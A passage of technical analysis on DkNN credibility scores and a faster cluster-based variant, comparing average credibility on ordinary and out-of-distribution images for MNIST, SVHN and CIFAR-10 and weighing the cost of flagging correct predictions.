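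Neighbour agreement therefore seems to react less to words that don't change a review's meaning. This might make flags steadier, but the experiments didn't use agreement to flag inputs or test whether low agreement predicts errors. They provide no evidence for or against the claim that DkNN is over-conservative.

For the film reviews and sentence pairs, the nearest training texts did not make sense to people as explanations, so seeing them would probably save a reviewer no time. This weakens the argument that showing a reviewer the nearest training examples lowers c.

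### Agreement across layers

DkNN assumes that an ordinary input lies near training examples of its own class at every layer, while an OOD input lies near one class at one layer and another class at the next. *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference* (Lehmann and Ebner, 2022) describes a faster method based on the same assumption. It groups the training examples at each layer into clusters and lists the classes that make up more than a share t of each cluster. A new input falls into one cluster per layer. If no class is on the lists for all of these clusters, the input's credibility is 0. Otherwise, its credibility depends on how often calibration examples of a class on all the lists fall into the same clusters, with less weight on early layers, where classes overlap.

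The table gives average credibility on ordinary images and then on OOD images. The OOD images were Japanese characters for MNIST, CIFAR-10 photographs for SVHN, and SVHN house numbers for CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 0.799, 0.081 | 0.501, 0.146 | 0.526, 0.221 |
| Clusters, t = 0.01 | 0.889, 0.164 | 0.702, 0.427 | 0.844, 0.565 |
| Clusters, t = 0.1 | 0.880, 0.124 | 0.451, 0.145 | 0.353, 0.150 |

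Raising t shortens the lists, so an input must meet the assumption more strictly. Average credibility on ordinary CIFAR-10 images then fell by 0.49. Since no score can fall by more than 1, at least about half of these images must have lost their best-supported class. Evidently, many ordinary photographs aren't close to clear examples of one class at every layer. DkNN is less strict because it adds up the neighbours from all layers, so a mismatch at one layer lowers the score without setting it to zero.

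DkNN's average credibility is close to 0.5 on both SVHN and CIFAR-10, although the networks classified 90% and 92% of the images correctly. As on MNIST, a user who read credibility as a probability would flag many correct answers. At L/c = 10, the cut-off would flag at least 44% of ordinary SVHN images, so at least 34 of every 100 images would be correct answers flagged unnecessarily. Flagging 44 images per 100 would still be worthwhile at that ratio if it caught five of the network's roughly ten errors. At L/c = 2, it would not be worthwhile even if it caught all ten.

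Lehmann and Ebner didn't set a threshold for flagging images or count how many would be flagged, so their results don't show that DkNN flags too many images in practice. Their main aim was speed, and the cluster method was roughly 4 to 15 times faster than DkNN on ordinary test images.
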